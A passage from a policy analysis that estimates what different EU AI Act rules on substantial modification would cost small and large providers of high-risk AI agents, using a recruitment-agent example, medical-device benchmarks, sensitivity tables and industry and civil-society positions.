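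The European Commission estimates that a small medical device manufacturer makes one quality-system change a year that needs a notified body's approval, and that the very largest make five. It also estimates about two such changes a year for each certified technical file. These estimates come from industry and experts, and they exclude changes too small to need approval. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 9,724 applications to change existing certificates, about three in ten of all applications in the Austrian survey.

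### A simple cost model

The yearly cost of a rule can be estimated as

yearly cost = N × s + N × t × R

where N is the number of changes a year, s the cost of screening one change, t the share of changes that trigger a new assessment, and R the cost of that assessment. The periodic review needs an extra term, because much of its cost depends on the number of reviews.

All the inputs are assumptions. Staff cost €100 an hour, which is between the Commission's rate and Bauer Group's.

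| Assumption | Small firm | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk agents | 1 | 10 |
| Changes a year, all agents together | 24 | 600 |
| Repeated self-assessment | €10,000 (100 hours) | €20,000 (200 hours) |
| Measuring one change | €2,000 | €500, because tests are automated |
| Periodic reviews | 2 a year, €4,000 each | 2 a year for each agent, €4,000 each |

The large provider's assessments cost more because its agents serve more countries and kinds of job. Both companies build on another company's model. The changes include small corrections as well as new tools, so the shares in the next table are lower than you would expect from the seven recruitment examples.

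| Rule | Screening per change (assumed) | Share triggered (assumed) | Small firm, per year | Large provider, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | €50 | 2% | €6,000 | €270,000 |
| Risk, any increase | €400 | 40% | €105,600 | €5,040,000 |
| Risk, with a minimum size | €400 | 10% | €33,600 | €1,440,000 |
| Action list | €50 | 10% | €25,200 | €1,230,000 |
| Measurement | €2,000 or €500 | 15% | €84,000 | €2,100,000 |
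| Frontier-model rules | €0 | 0% | €0 | €0 |
| Periodic review | €25 to log it | Half of the reviews | €18,600 | €295,000 |

Under the strict risk rule, the small firm would spend 24 × €400 = €9,600 on screening and 24 × 40% × €10,000 = €96,000 on new assessments. Together, these come to 1,056 hours of work, well over half a year for one employee. If the rule counted only added risk above a minimum size, the cost would fall by about two thirds, but the firm would still have to screen every change just as carefully.

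Under the measurement rule, screening costs the small firm more than the assessments do (€48,000 of €84,000). The large provider pays a quarter as much per test because it has automated its tests. This rule therefore favours large companies more than the other rules do.

Medical devices provide a rough check, since a certified device file has about two changes a year that need a notified body. For the small firm's one agent, the strict risk rule would trigger 9.6 assessments a year. The action list and the risk rule with a minimum size would each trigger 2.4, much closer to the device rate.

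The strict risk rule would also be expensive across the EU. The European Commission estimates that up to 7,425 companies provide systems that may be high-risk. If each had the small firm's costs, the rule would cost them €784 million a year in total, more than the impact assessment's highest estimate for compliance and verification combined. Many of those companies sell products other than agents and change them less often, so the real total would be lower.

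### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the small firm under the strict risk rule, where the starting result is €105,600.

| Assumption | Range | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a repeated assessment | €800 to €64,000 | €17,280 to €624,000 |
| Number of changes | 6 to 100 | €26,400 to €440,000 |
| Share triggered | 5% to 80% | €21,600 to €201,600 |
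| Screening per change | €100 to €800 | €98,400 to €115,200 |

The cost of a repeated assessment affects the result most. Its lower limit is Jori's eight hours of paperwork at €100 an hour, and its upper limit is Bauer Group's highest estimate for a first assessment. The actual cost depends largely on how much old evidence the provider can reuse, so guidance on reuse could save as much money as a higher threshold.

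If a notified body did the small firm's 9.6 reviews a year, its fees alone would add about €115,000 annually at BSI's minimum prices, or €504,000 at the average fee for a device's technical file. A threshold that a provider can afford when it assesses itself may be too expensive for a company that needs outside review, such as some providers of biometric systems.

### Harm missed and fixes delayed

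The model includes only providers' expenses. The frontier-model rules would cost the recruitment agent's provider nothing because they would cover none of its changes, but this figure leaves out the harm that any mistakes would do to applicants.

In the earlier example, removing the recruiters' approval led to 24 more wrong rejections in every 1,000, or 288 a year at 1,000 rejections a month. Suppose a new €10,000 assessment persuades the company to keep the approval step, and recruiters spend a minute on each email at €40 an hour, which adds €8,000 a year. The total of €18,000 works out at about €63 for each wrong rejection avoided. Not all of those applicants would have got the job, but €63 is little compared with even a few weeks' wages. The same assessment would be a waste of money for a calendar tool that cannot affect the ranking.

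A strict rule can also cause harm by delaying improvements. If one person does the 100 hours of work for a new assessment, that delays the change by about two and a half weeks. If the agent ranks 1,000 applicants a month and the change would prevent five wrong rankings in every 100, the agent would rank about 29 more applicants wrongly during the delay.

If a security fix has to wait for the assessment, attackers have more time to exploit the flaw. Article 3(23) has no exception for such fixes, whereas the guidance on medical devices and on the Cyber Resilience Act treats most of them as minor. The recruitment agent's provider could switch off the affected tool in the meantime. That works well for web search, but not for a flaw in how the agent reads CVs, because the agent can't do its job without reading them.

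### How providers would respond

Companies would combine or split their changes depending on the rule. Under a strict rule, the small firm could combine its changes into one release every three months. It would then pay for four assessments a year instead of 9.6 and save €56,000, but a finished correction would wait more than six weeks on average before its assessment began. Under a rule with a minimum size, a provider would gain by splitting a large change into pieces that each stay below that minimum. Comparing every version with the original baseline removes that advantage.

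A strict rule also makes it more valuable to declare changes in advance. The European Commission expects agreed change plans to save device manufacturers about 30% of the fees for changes, or €477.6 million a year, after allowing for the cost of the plans. The same percentage saving on the small firm's assessment costs under the strict risk rule would be €28,800 a year. This is a good incentive when it leads to declarations as specific as the calendar example, but a declaration that covers everything would save the firm even more.

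*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how high compliance costs encourage companies to get around the Act's requirements, while heavy fines encourage them to keep to its wording. To keep its agent out of the high-risk class, for example, a provider might describe a new decision-making function as preparatory work. The fines the paper mentions, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, apply to prohibited practices. For other breaches, Mills gives a maximum of €15 million or 3%, which is still far more than any yearly cost in the model.

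Other companies may stop improving a product or withdraw it. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of medical device companies in the EU had cut their product ranges to cope with the newer, more complex rules. Those rules cover much more than product changes, so the study doesn't show what a strict threshold would do by itself.

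Under its written criteria, Bauer Group would keep an AI system out of the EU market if the system needed third-party assessment, or if compliance would cost more than 15% of its contribution margin (sales minus the costs that rise with them) over three years. Under the 15% limit, the small firm would need a margin of about €2.1 million over three years to justify the strict risk rule's costs, but only about €500,000 for the action list.

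### Industry and civil society

The European AI Forum, an industry network, asked lawmakers in EAIF (2025) to remove or narrow provisions that "add burden without safety gain". The risk rule without a minimum size fits that description quite well. It makes the small firm do 7.2 more assessments a year than the version with a minimum, at a cost of €72,000, for changes that by definition add very little risk.

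In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the ITIF think tank, Nagrath (2026) expects compliance costs and fines based on worldwide turnover to leave US companies with less money for innovation, but gives no cost per system. The argument is stronger when the rule is unclear, because a company that can't tell whether a change is substantial has to choose between a possible fine and paying for an assessment it may not need. This favours a rule with predictable results, such as a list of actions, over one that triggers fewer assessments but is harder to predict.

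Civil-society groups have good reason to distrust savings that make companies harder to check. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk class. It put the saving at no more than €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 for each company affected. Outsiders would no longer have been able to see who had claimed the exemption. Lawmakers instead kept a shorter form of registration. A public list of changes that providers judged not to be substantial might be similarly cheap, since providers should be recording their reasons anyway.

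### When the customer adds the tool

If the retail chain's own administrator connects web search to the recruitment agent and this counts as a substantial modification, the chain pays for the new assessment. It would cost the chain more than it would cost the software company, because the chain has no technical documentation or test results of its own to reuse. Bauer Group's figures for a first assessment, €32,000 to €64,000 and then €12,000 to €25,000 a year, are therefore the better guide. A chain without a suitable quality management system would also have to set one up.

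Chains could also duplicate each other's work. If 50 chains each connected the same search tool, their separate assessments would cost at least €1.6 million in total. The software company could assess the tool once for €10,000 to €20,000 and offer it to all of them. It would also not have to give 50 new providers the documents and technical access they need.

The choice of rule affects customers differently from providers. An administrator can apply an action list by looking at the settings. Under a measurement rule, the chain would need the baseline version and a set of test applications, which it probably doesn't have. A purpose rule would cost it nothing unless it used the agent for something new. A strict risk rule would be the most expensive. CERRE warns, in the related case of general-purpose assistants, that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the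 Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

Even a chain that never makes a substantial modification has to stop its staff from making one by accident. It must decide who may change the agent's settings, and that person has to check each new connection before switching it on. At the €50 per change assumed for an action list, checking 24 changes a year would cost €1,200. The software company could save its customers most of that by locking the connections it hasn't assessed.
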